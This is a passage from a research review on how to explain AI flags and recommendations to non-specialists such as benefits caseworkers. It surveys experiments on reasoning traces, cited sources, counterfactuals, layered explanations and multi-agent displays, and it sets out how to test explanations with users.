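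People were equally accurate with reasoning traces and two-sided arguments. With traces, they accepted right answers more often than they did without an explanation, and wrong answers about as often. With two-sided arguments, their acceptance of right answers rose by less, but they also accepted wrong answers less often than they did without an explanation.

The difference matters when one error is worse than the other. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does 3 units of harm and rejecting a right one does 1, as with the benefits office's wrongful stops and overpayments. For 100 answers, half of them right, the total harm would be about 101 units with the answer alone, 100 with arguments for it, 94 with the trace and 87 with arguments on both sides. One-sided arguments raised accuracy by 4.5 points, but under these assumptions they would barely reduce the total harm.

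#### Whether the other explanations did harm

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that measure, participants who saw no explanation did worst, at 47.3%. In a footnote, they acknowledge this and suggest that those participants knew too little to judge an answer shown by itself.

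The claim of harm holds only for one-sided arguments, and only on a different measure, the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Recalculated from the paper's accuracy and recall figures, that share is about 53% with no explanation, 58% with one-sided arguments and 47% with two-sided ones, close to the figures in the table. The two measures give different results because one-sided arguments increased acceptance of right answers even more than acceptance of wrong ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of the answers people accepted. A caseworker who read such arguments would wrongly stop more payments, even though a larger share of her stops would be justified.

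None of these differences is conclusive, because each group made only about 200 judgements and chance could easily produce a gap in accuracy of 6 or 7 points. Even with the best explanations, people were far from reliable, considering that guessing would have been right half the time.

Two-sided arguments may also hurt people who already know the answer. Participants who said they knew it were right 80.0% of the time with the answer alone, but only 61.5% of the time with arguments on both sides. Those who thought they might solve the problem given more time did better with the arguments, at 64.0% compared with 47.4%. These subgroups are small, but a well-written objection could plausibly make someone doubt a correct answer.

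Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. When people rated a reasoning trace as helpful for understanding how the AI got its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and their judgement was correct 55.8% of the time. When they rated the trace as unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and their judgement was correct 66.7% of the time.

A different model wrote the arguments, so they are evidence about whether the answer is right, not about how the first model reached it, and tests of faithfulness don't apply to them. An office that used them would have to label them clearly, because a caseworker could easily mistake an argument that a flag may be right for an explanation of why the system raised it.

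### Sources and quoted passages

When an AI gives arguments on both sides, the reader is still comparing one piece of AI text with another, whereas a source lets her compare the answer with something the AI didn't write. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and responses from a fictional AI called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with supporting details and whether it had clickable sources.

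Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Both made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, so a participant's confidence did not indicate that she had received sources, the more helpful of the two.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the supporting details contradicted each other. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had such contradictions, so this is weak evidence for a general conclusion. Still, it suggests that using a second language model to polish an explanation could remove a contradiction that would have warned the reader.

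#### How much of the source to show

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. In one article, giving predators other food had cut their raids on nests from 53% to 22%. The false version gave a 35% rise in breeding success, which is just as believable to someone who hasn't read the article.

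In one experiment, three groups judged whether facts extracted from articles were correct. One group got the whole article, a second got the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the fact, and a third got a language model's explanation of why the fact was correct. People given the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those given the whole article, and took less time. People given explanations were also quick, but they missed more errors, even though the model sometimes pointed out that a fact was wrong when asked to justify it.

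Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who relied on excerpts were more likely to miss relevant information, and they recommend the full text for complex answers. A search for paragraphs that resemble an answer may leave out a paragraph that qualifies that answer.

For the flagged claim, the equivalent of a quoted paragraph is the payroll entry, which shows the worker's name, date of birth, address and tax number. If the address is in a town where the claimant has never lived, the caseworker can see that without knowing how the matcher works. But the matcher chose this entry because it resembles the claimant's record, so the caseworker also needs an easy way to check whether the register lists other people with the same name.

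#### Sources that nobody opens

Links to references help only the users who follow them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) measured how often users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on references, and found that they did so less than 25% of the time on every platform. Rates were highest with ChatGPT, where users hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

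Clicking on a citation isn't always enough either. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that chatbots' citations can misrepresent a source or refer to one that doesn't exist. A reader who takes such a citation as proof would be worse off than if she had seen none.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who used a language model that cited sources made more accurate judgements but, despite their expertise, also relied on some of its wrong advice. The experiment had no group that saw the advice without citations, so it can't show whether the citations caused the false reliance. The paper suggests testing this by pairing advice with evidence that supports it, contradicts it or is merely on the same topic.

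Irons and colleagues put the relevant passage next to the answer, so users didn't have to click to see it. The benefits office could likewise show the payroll entry beside the claimant's own details.

### Counterfactuals for lay users

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people with little experience of lending decided whether to approve eight loans. Some decided without AI. Others saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy, either alone or with one of four explanations: similar past cases, a feature attribution, an if-then rule, or three counterfactual versions of the application.

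Counterfactuals seemed to improve accuracy (p = 0.015), but the result missed the threshold of 0.01 that Cau and Spano had set in advance because they were testing several hypotheses. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement was larger when the AI was wrong, which is when people most need help, though this still needs to be confirmed. But participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions, so an office that chose explanations by asking users which was clearest might reject the more useful one.

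The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect on whether people followed its predictions than any explanation did. High confidence multiplied the odds that they followed a prediction by about 3.4. In this set of loans, confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy, because the AI was right on two of the four high-confidence predictions and three of the four low-confidence ones. Participants could have noticed this beforehand, because they had practised on eight other loans with the same mix and learned the right answer after each one.

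A conversation may make counterfactuals easier to use. Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025), in *Show Me How*, built a chatbot that suggested ways to lower a patient's predicted risk of heart disease. Unfiltered counterfactuals can be absurd or dangerous, such as recommending intensive running to an 80-year-old with a heart condition. The researchers restricted the suggestions to things a patient can change and had a language model check whether they were feasible.

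In one study, 34 non-experts played patients and used a chatbot for three tasks, such as finding a way to reduce a patient's risk. Between 82% and 94% of them completed each task. The study had no comparison group without the chatbot, and participants could complete the tasks by using the advice without judging whether it was sound.

The participants' behaviour gives some reason to doubt that they would have noticed bad advice. Among those who had used chatbots before, 65% checked the recommendations against the charts, compared with 29% of the novices. The novices also asked fewer follow-up questions, and one said they trusted the application because they had seen no reason to mistrust it. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect over-reliance but did not measure it.

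### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The office could change when the caseworker sees the explanation, rather than the explanation itself. If she has to record her own view first, she can't simply adopt the system's. This might have helped the caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment. They lost the most accuracy on easy questions, which they would often have answered correctly on their own.

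Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion (in most cases with an explanation), and then made a final choice. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. The AI was right on 11 of the 15 students, or 73%, so they would have done about as well by copying it every time.

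In one explanation, the researchers had hidden an instruction telling participants to choose the wrong option. Of those who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction, and in 45% of cases people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion. But the instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was right and the AI agreed with it, so people had little reason to read further. Across the whole experiment, people spent a little over half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

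Reading this way saves time, but when the caseworker and the system make the same mistake, she will probably skip the explanation that might have revealed it. At the benefits office, for example, both might draw the same wrong conclusion from a matching name and date of birth.

Participants took about four times as long to make their final choice with a text explanation as with none, but taking longer was not associated with better decisions. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on difficult cases.

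Everyone in this analysis chose first, so the experiment can't show what difference that made, but Spillner and colleagues cite two earlier studies that can. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, designs that forced people to think, including one where they decided first, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, though participants liked these designs less. In a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues, people who decided first agreed with the AI less often, which is an improvement only if the AI was wrong in the additional cases they rejected.

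Cau and Spano describe evidence that such prompts mainly benefit people who enjoy effortful thinking. In their own study, which had no such prompts, these people were no more accurate than others. An office that adopts the method may therefore help some of its caseworkers more than others.

### Attention drawn away from the evidence

Reading an explanation can take time away from looking at the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers, reviewed AI suggestions for changing a shift plan, six with explanations and six without. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

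With explanations, the median share of looking time participants spent on the plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent on the suggestions and explanations rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. They accepted about the same number of suggestions either way, averaging 4.4 out of six without explanations and 4.5 with them.

Rollwagen and colleagues take the shift in attention to mean that people had less need to check the plan themselves. It could equally mean that they checked less than they should have. The study didn't measure whether the accepted suggestions were good, so its results can't distinguish between these readings. The explanations were short phrases, such as "reduction of overstaffing", that described the purpose of a change. A manager could learn only from the plan whether the change would leave an inexperienced nurse alone on a night shift.

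Another part of the study tested forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need. Participants could easily find the days that required action, which the system marked. When a shaded band showed how uncertain each forecast was, many couldn't identify the most or least uncertain days, even with a written guide to the band. Their confidence in their decisions also fell, from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. The participants had long experience of scheduling, so their difficulty was with the statistics.

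### What lets a non-expert check an answer

A good way to judge an explanation is to ask whether it would look different if the answer were wrong. The Bellmoor paragraph would read the same whether the wages belonged to the claimant or to a stranger with her name and date of birth, so the caseworker can't tell from it whose wages they are, however carefully she reads it. The payroll entry would probably look different, because a stranger is likely to have a different address and should have a different tax number.

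This would explain much of the pattern in the experiments. A language model can justify a wrong answer almost as fluently as a right one, so a one-sided rationale mainly changes how often people agree with the model. A passage from the source usually doesn't support a wrong answer, and readers can notice that without knowing anything about the AI. Arguments against an answer fall between these two. They help if the objections to wrong answers are stronger than the objections to right ones, but readers have to trust that they are unless they can check the facts in them.

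Seeing the evidence helps only readers who can recognise a mistake in it. A patient shown the laboratory report behind a treatment recommendation may not be able to do that. A second doctor's opinion would help her more, as would knowing how often the system is right for patients like her.

For the flagged claim, the evidence favours something like the following in place of the original paragraph:

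> Payroll records list wages from Bellmoor Cleaning for a person with the claimant's name and date of birth. The payroll entry has a different address from the claimant's and no tax number, so this may be another person. Both records are shown below.

The first sentence reports the match without assuming the wages are the claimant's. The next two give the caseworker a reason to doubt the match, and she can check both against the records. She could also record her own view of the file before the flag appears, but she may not have an extra minute per claim, and she would need to learn later how the claim turned out.

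None of these experiments tested this combination or involved decisions about stopping benefits. The best evidence for showing sources comes from factual questions and news articles, where one passage often gives the answer. A benefits file is harder to interpret, because a different address might mean that the record belongs to a different woman or that the claimant moved last month and her employer still has her old address. The records can't show which is true, so the caseworker has to ask the claimant.

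## Presenting a multi-component system to a non-specialist

The provenance record for the flagged claim contains good reasons to doubt the Bellmoor link, including a missing tax number and a match score only 2 points above the cut-off. It also contains extracted bank statements, version numbers and the full instructions to the language model. A caseworker with five minutes per file won't notice the missing tax number among all this, so the office has to decide in advance which few lines she sees.

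Agencies are starting to face this choice. According to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), Maryland has contracted with Anthropic for an assistant to help caseworkers verify documents in a programme that processes more than 150,000 by hand each month.

### Two explanations of one flag

A poor explanation passes on only the risk model's output:

> High risk of overpayment. Risk score: 64 (threshold: 60). Model confidence: 91%.

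The 91% is the risk model's confidence if the Bellmoor wages belong to the claimant, so it leaves out the chance that they don't. The caseworker has nothing to check, but the number may still sway her. Cau and Spano found that high stated confidence made people much more likely to follow an AI's prediction.

A layered explanation puts what she needs for the decision first and keeps the rest one click away:

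> **The wages behind this flag may belong to someone else.** The payroll register lists wages from Bellmoor Cleaning for a person with the claimant's name and date of birth. Without these wages, the system would not have flagged the claim. The payroll entry has a different address (8 Quay Street) and no tax number, and the claimant's bank statements show no payments from Bellmoor Cleaning. However, she moved recently, so the employer may have her old address. The weakest step is linking the payroll entry to the claimant. In 50 earlier flags with a match like this, the wages were the claimant's in 27. The checks to make before stopping the payment are whether 8 Quay Street appears in her earlier tenancy agreements and whether she says she has worked for Bellmoor Cleaning. Both records, an explanation of how the system matched them, the risk score and the full log are available on request.

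### What comes first and what on request

The new version opens with the doubt because some caseworkers will read only one line, as the hurried participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment suggest. The risk score comes last because it can't help the caseworker find out whose wages these are.

Layering is a popular idea with little evidence behind it. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) draws on a survey and interviews to propose a short plain-language summary, which users can expand to see the passages that influenced the result. This design has not yet been tested with a working prototype. People also seldom open optional material, as the low click rates on chatbots' references showed. The office should therefore use the first screen for facts that could change what the caseworker does, such as the missing tax number, and leave details like the software version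 for the expanded view.

Showing non-specialists every explanation at once can also mislead them. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about an AI's score for a credit card application. Each saw three kinds of explanation separately and then together on a dashboard. Together, the three contained the answers to all the researchers' questions. Participants mostly settled on the explanation they found most intuitive and used it for everything, including questions it couldn't answer. They took another explanation's apparent agreement as confirmation, and some ignored explanations that didn't fit.

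The layout also has to work for people who can't see it. A blind caseworker would miss the mismatched address if the office marked it only in red. *From Plots to Words* (Keleşoğlu, Sobczak and Domańska, 2026) presents a forecasting system that describes its results in text instead of charts, partly so that a screen reader can read them aloud. A language model rated the fullest version up to 32% better than a description based on the numbers alone, but no blind users have tried it.

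### Naming the components

The layered explanation mentions only one step and describes it by what it did. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026) proposes labelling every step with the agent that performed it and that agent's role, such as "Curator" for one that gathers information or "Co-Author" for one that helps with a draft. A label can suggest what to check. A user may want to look at the sources a curator chose, and should check that a co-author's draft still expresses what she meant. The paper also proposes that the system explain its uncertainty, how its agents divided the work, and how they settled disagreements.

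This position paper includes no user test and gives reasons for caution about its own proposal. People may trust a result more because several agents worked on it or because one is called a specialist. Jang and Sundar also complain that ChatGPT's agent mode shows so many steps that users may lose the will to supervise it.

Zheng, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Based Requirements Engineering for Explainable Multi-Agent Educational Systems*, developed more detailed role descriptions for a medical training simulator. They wrote a profile for each agent, covering its goal, model, data and triggers, and what it can explain. The diagnostic agent, for example, can show how strongly a test result points to a disease. More than 78% of the medical students surveyed afterwards felt that the simulator had improved their clinical reasoning. No group used it without the profiles, so this result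 applies only to the simulator as a whole. The profiles were a tool for designing the system, and some of their details would be unwise to show caseworkers. One profile gives the name "Dr. Eva" to a component that looks up examination findings by fixed rules, and the title encourages users to defer to it more than they should.

#### XAgen

XAgen is the most developed tool for showing non-programmers how a team of agents works. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 12 people who work with such systems. Ten were technical staff or their managers, and two were subject experts with limited knowledge of AI. The interviewees wanted to see what each agent did, which one was responsible for a failure, and whether each output was good. One described waiting ten minutes for a run to finish to check a single fix.

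XAgen turns the raw log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools that lights up step by step as the agents work. A language model grades each output against the task's goals, and a ring around each step shows that step's average grade over past runs. Users can comment on an output, change an agent's instructions and run the work again.

Eight people with varying experience of building AI systems then tried to repair two workflows that the researchers had set up badly, one for designing a web page and one for summarising research. They used XAgen for one and raw logs with a commercial dashboard for the other. They rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked the flowchart best, though some complained that the outputs behind it were still dense text. The study didn't measure whether XAgen helped them find more errors or find them faster, but Wang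 and colleagues plan to measure this next.

These users were repairing a system, whereas a caseworker must decide about one person. The flowchart would suit an analyst investigating a run of wrongful flags. For the caseworker, a map of four components is mostly a distraction when the doubt concerns a single link. An average grade could mislead her, because a matcher that is right on 95% of claims may have relied on only a name and date of birth for this one.

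### Showing that two components disagree

The best experiment on showing people when a system's components disagree gives a discouraging result. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. A language model assessed each car from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate ones agreed.

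| Separate verdicts | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed and shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed, but hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed and shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing agreement made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing disagreement had almost no effect. Participants may not have known how to interpret disagreement, because the screen didn't show whether it indicated a problem, and each written explanation supported only its own verdict. They also never learned the right answers, so they couldn't work out from experience what disagreement meant.

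Separate advisers may affect people differently from the parts of one system. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from panels of up to five AIs on tasks such as predicting someone's income. Strong consensus again led to over-reliance, but a single dissenting AI made people less inclined to conform, and wide disagreement confused them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of two AI agents, and under-reliance rose when the agents disagreed. A combined verdict like the one in the car experiment may make a conflict between components look already settled.

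Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate outputs only when they conflict, stating what the conflict means for reliability, and explaining the conflict. Nobody has tested this combination. The layered explanation follows their suggestion by contrasting the payroll register with the bank statements and telling the caseworker how often such matches have been right. It doesn't mention that the name and date of birth agree in three databases. If all three copy the employer's payroll filing, any mistake in the filing appears in all of them, so their agreement adds no evidence.

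However, if the system shows only conflicts, caseworkers will learn that a screen without a warning means the components agreed, and may then trust that agreement too much. The office could limit this by sometimes training caseworkers with old claims that the components agreed on but got wrong.

### Uncertainty from several steps

Jang and Sundar propose stating each agent's uncertainty separately, for example by noting that one agent relied on few sources. This helps locate the problem, but the caseworker still has to combine figures in different units, from components that tend to make errors on the same claims.

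The office can avoid the problem by measuring how often the system's final output is correct. It investigates a random sample of past flags that were based on a name and a date of birth, and counts how often the wages were the claimant's. The resulting figure, 27 in 50, reflects every error in the system's earlier components that affected the output, including errors nobody has identified.

If nothing else is wrong with the claim, the probability of an overpayment is no higher than the probability that the wages are hers. Based on the sample, that second probability is estimated at 54%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 67%. Even the upper end is below the 75% needed to justify stopping the payment, so the caseworker should look for more evidence first.

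A count seems better than a percentage or a shaded band, because it shows how small the sample is, and hospital managers who tried to read uncertainty bands struggled. Nobody has tested this on caseworkers, so it is a guess. If there are only three or four similar claims, the office should leave the number out and tell the caseworker that it doesn't know how reliable such matches are.

### Facts the reader can check

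Each reason for doubt comes with something the caseworker can check, such as an address or a bank statement. She can't verify the count of 27 in 50, so the screen should show that it comes from the office's own investigations. The argument for marking facts this way is based on the experiments in which sources helped people reject wrong answers, but the marks themselves are untested.

The claimant can check different things. She can't see the payroll register, and the office shouldn't send her an address that may be another woman's. But she knows where she has worked, so a letter to her can be much shorter:

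> We have a record of wages from Bellmoor Cleaning under your name and date of birth. If you have never worked there, please tell us by 14 March and we will look into it. Your payment will continue in the meantime.

The question in this letter is about the one fact she knows better than anyone else. The letter doesn't mention a risk score, which she couldn't confirm or dispute.

### Explanations built in dialogue

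The office could let a reader ask questions instead of guessing what she will want to know. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Guha and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype chatbot that answers users' questions about a system that learns to define categories from examples. When a user asks a question, the software gives a language model the provenance of the result, including the data sources and how the system extracted the examples. The model then answers at whatever level of detail the user seems to need.

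The evaluation used language models instead of people. Models played six kinds of user, including an AI engineer and a curious citizen, and another model marked the conversations out of five. The explanations to the curious citizen scored 5.0 for correctness but only 3.4 for transparency.

In one published conversation, a simulated user asks how a category of Oscar-winning actors treats an actor who won for something other than acting. The chatbot correctly replies that the metadata doesn't cover this, but then takes the gap as a sign that the category is only about acting awards. In a benefits office, a chatbot making the same mistake could find an employer's tax number missing and claim that the employer never had one.

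Xuan and colleagues tested a more careful kind of dialogue with 316 people. Their chatbot compares each question with a description of what the current explanation can and can't show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot says why and presents one that can. Participants used it on two credit applications, asking at least five questions about each. They then answered questions about two new applications without the chatbot, and for some of these the right response was that the explanation didn't contain the answer.

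| What participants had used | Recognised the limits of a feature attribution | Recognised the limits of a curve showing how one fact affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that only pointed out the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied the missing explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who had used the full chatbot also did better on questions that the explanation did answer, so they hadn't just learned to reply "cannot tell" to everything. Even so, they missed more than a third of the limits after an average of over seven minutes with it. A caseworker with five minutes per file couldn't do this for each claim, but the method might work well in training. The study measured how well people understood explanations, not whether they made better decisions.

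### When no adequate explanation exists

Sometimes the honest course is to tell the caseworker that the system can't explain the flag. This applies if the matcher's supplier has deleted its records, or if the same claim gets flagged in only half of its reruns. A language model will write a fluent paragraph in either case, so the decision can't be left to it. Ordinary software should check that the required entries are in the provenance record and, if they aren't, replace the explanation with a fixed message:

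> The system can't show why it linked this payroll entry to the claimant, because the matching record is missing. Do not stop the payment on the basis of this flag. Ask the claimant for her payslips.

The message's last sentence matters as much as its first. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, pointing out a limit helped much less than pointing it out and supplying what was missing. If the message ended after its first sentence, the caseworker would still have a flagged claim and might guess at the missing information.

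### Reasons that a language model adds or drops

Even with a complete record, the language model can change the reasons when it writes the explanation. The most common error that Van den Bulck and colleagues found was presenting a fact in someone's favour as a reason against them. The most faithful of their five models did this to 3% of favourable facts, and the small models to more than half. It is an easy mistake to make when the model has to explain a decision that went against the person. In a third of the student cases, all three top factors pointed towards passing. Two models then made up problems, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". At the benefits office, a model could present a long record of punctual paperwork as a sign that the claimant knows how to exploit the system.

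Models also leave things out. In the credit cases, the two small models omitted between 5% and 9% of the top three factors. Less obviously, a strong model mentioned fewer than half as many of the secondary facts about law school applicants when it used part of its 250 words to assure them that race and gender had played no role.

Strict instructions don't prevent this. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a language model the four strongest factors behind a credit score, each marked as raising or lowering the risk, and asked for two or three sentences. In the case they audited, the model described three factors as raising the risk when they had lowered it. This is a single case, and the model was very small by current standards, but their conclusion that someone has to check the text after the model writes it also holds for larger models.

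*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) automates that check. One language model extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the finished text into a table. A simple program lists where the table differs from the original attribution, and the model that wrote the text revises it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%.

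The check can fail because extraction goes wrong, as it did in 6 of the 100 narratives that Van den Bulck and colleagues verified by hand. Comparing ranks, directions and values also won't catch an invented motive, such as a suggestion that the claimant hid the job. The check treats the source table as correct, so it won't catch a wrong link from the record matcher either. Error rates can also vary with the kind of content. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), between 87% and 100% of a model's statements passed automatic checks, depending on the type of analysis they described.

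The office can reduce the risk further by giving the language model less to write. Nearly every line of the layered explanation is a value from the provenance record or a count from past investigations, and a template can insert both. Hong and Roth found that a fixed template conveyed more about a model's behaviour than a fluent rewrite did, although readers tend to prefer flowing prose. If the office wants a language model to write the opening sentence, it can reject any draft that includes a fact missing from the record or omits one on the required list, and use the template after three failed attempts.

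## Testing the explanation with the people who will use it

To find out whether the layered explanation improves decisions, the office has to run a trial in which caseworkers judge claims whose true status the office already knows.

Researchers rarely test explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search, of which only 128 (0.7%) included a test with people. The true share is probably higher, because the search relied on phrases such as "user evaluation" in titles and abstracts. Nauta and colleagues surveyed 300 papers from leading conferences and found that about one in five involved users. Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Some asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, and 13 papers didn't report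 how many people took part.

### Setting up the trial

The participants should be caseworkers, both new and experienced, who did not help design the explanation. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 reliance experiments, 20 of which used lay people or crowd workers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) recruited 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models heavily. Students may not know that someone who has just moved can have two valid addresses, so they could misread evidence that a caseworker would understand.

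The claims should be past ones that the office has investigated thoroughly and that no participant has handled. The explanations, including the bad ones, have to come from the system as it will run in practice. A random sample of flagged claims will contain plenty of system errors, because 60 of every 100 flagged claims are correct. But if a system is right 95% of the time, someone who judges 40 cases will see only about two errors, which is too few to measure over-reliance. Researchers therefore often include extra errors. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated AI that was wrong in 6 of 24 cases. An office that adds errors has to weight the results to match the system's real mix of right and wrong outputs, and its participants may still be warier than they would be at work.

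The office then assigns caseworkers to groups at random. Everyone gets the same files, flags and time limit, and the instructions state the consequences of each error and how many flagged claims are wrong. One group gets no explanation, so the office can separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the flag. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people judged whether plates of food were high in fat. They were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendation and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation, so most of the improvement came from the recommendation.

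Randomising caseworkers is safer than randomising claims. A caseworker who learns from one explanation to compare addresses will probably keep doing so when the next flag has no explanation, which would hide some of the explanations' benefit.

The main result is each caseworker's decision. If caseworkers can write to the claimant before deciding, the trial should offer that option and attach a drawback to using it. The office can also log how long caseworkers take and whether they open the payroll entry. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looks for signs of over-reliance in mouse and keyboard activity. Logs like these may help explain a result, but a caseworker can open the right record and still misread it.

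Claimants need a separate trial because they make a different decision from caseworkers, which is whether to contest a stopped payment. The office could ask volunteers to learn an invented work history and then give them a letter about a stopped payment. It would count how many contest the wrongful stops and how many contest the justified ones. This test is weaker than the one for caseworkers because volunteers know an invented history less well than claimants know their own.

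### Whether higher stakes change reliance

People may rely on AI differently in a trial than in real decisions, where a mistake could mean someone loses their home. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people recruited online diagnose an invented bone disease in virtual creatures, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other group read that it was life-threatening and that they would lose a £4.50 bonus unless they were more accurate.

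Higher stakes increased over-reliance, although Johnson had expected them to reduce it. The high-stakes group spent longer on each case but was no more accurate. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first diagnosis when the AI disagreed, but this advantage disappeared with high stakes. The published estimates suggest that extra time made no difference in the high-stakes group, though Johnson describes the change as increasing deference to wrong advice.

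The experiment was small, and having a few pounds at stake is not the same as being responsible for someone's housing. Raees and Papangelis also describe earlier work in which people over-relied less when a correct answer was worth more. The office therefore can't adjust its results for the missing stakes, because it doesn't know in which direction real stakes would change them. It can make the test more realistic by using real files and the usual time limit. It should also keep hurried participants in the analysis, since some caseworkers will be in a hurry at work too.

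### What the trial could find

Suppose the office compares three groups. One sees the flag alone, one also gets the layered explanation, which has evidence on both sides, and one gets a persuasive paragraph arguing that the flag is right. These invented results are per 100 flagged claims, 40 of them wrong and 60 right:

| What caseworkers saw | Wrong claims stopped | Right claims stopped | Accuracy | Cost |
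|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 28 | 6 | 82% | 30 |
| Flag and two-sided explanation | 35 | 7 | 88% | 26 |
| Flag and persuasive explanation | 36 | 12 | 84% | 40 |

Both explanations raise accuracy, but the persuasive one also increases the total loss. The two-sided explanation prevents 7 overpayments and causes 1 more wrongful stop, which reduces the loss by 7 − 3 = 4 units. The persuasive explanation prevents 8 overpayments but causes 6 more wrongful stops, which increases the loss by 18 − 8 = 10 units, to 40. The office would lose the same amount by ignoring the flags and paying everyone.

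These conclusions hold whether an official considers a wrongful stop 2, 3 or even 6 times as bad as an overpayment. The two-sided explanation beats the flag alone as long as a wrongful stop is less than 7 times as bad, and the persuasive one does worse whenever a wrongful stop is more than 1⅓ times as bad.

### Measures of reliance

The cost shows whether an explanation helped, but not how it changed the way caseworkers used the flags. The simplest measures of that are the share of wrong flags they followed (over-reliance) and the share of right flags they rejected (under-reliance). With the flag alone, over-reliance is 6/60, or 10%, and under-reliance is 12/40, or 30%. With the two-sided explanation, the rates are 12% and 12.5%, and with the persuasive one, 20% and 10%.

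These shares don't reveal whether the flag changed anyone's mind. About half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore also use people's decisions before they saw the advice:

relative AI reliance = (wrong first decisions corrected after right advice) / (all wrong first decisions followed by right advice)

relative self-reliance = (right first decisions kept despite wrong advice) / (all right first decisions followed by wrong advice)

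Suppose the caseworkers in the first group had first judged the 100 claims without the flags and decided to stop 20 of the wrong claims and 4 of the right ones. The flags then lead them to stop 8 more wrong claims and 2 more right ones. Their relative AI reliance is 8/20, or 40%, and their relative self-reliance is 54/56, or 96%.

The 96%, though high, leaves out four of the six wrongful stops. In those four cases the caseworker and the system made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to measure. These stops harm claimants as much as the others do, and a good explanation might have prevented them. Two of the 22 experiments used a scheme that includes such cases, because it classifies all eight combinations of first decision, advice and final decision.

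Recording a first decision also tends to reduce over-reliance, which is the behaviour the trial is supposed to measure. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this procedure. If caseworkers normally see the flag as soon as they open a file, their over-reliance at work could be worse than the trial results suggest. Johnson avoided this by having participants judge all the cases without AI and then judge them again, in a different order, with advice. People in the pilot studies didn't notice the repetition, but a caseworker would probably remember a real claimant's file. The office could instead have a separate group judge the claims without flags. This would show how often the flags changed decisions on average, but not which caseworkers changed their minds.

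*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the weight of advice is the only common measure that extends to numerical judgements. It is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between the advice and their first estimate. A caseworker who first puts an overpayment at €200, sees the system's figure of €400 and settles on €350 gives the advice a weight of 0.75. Whether the caseworker relied on the system too much depends on the true amount.

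### Judging a choice by what was known

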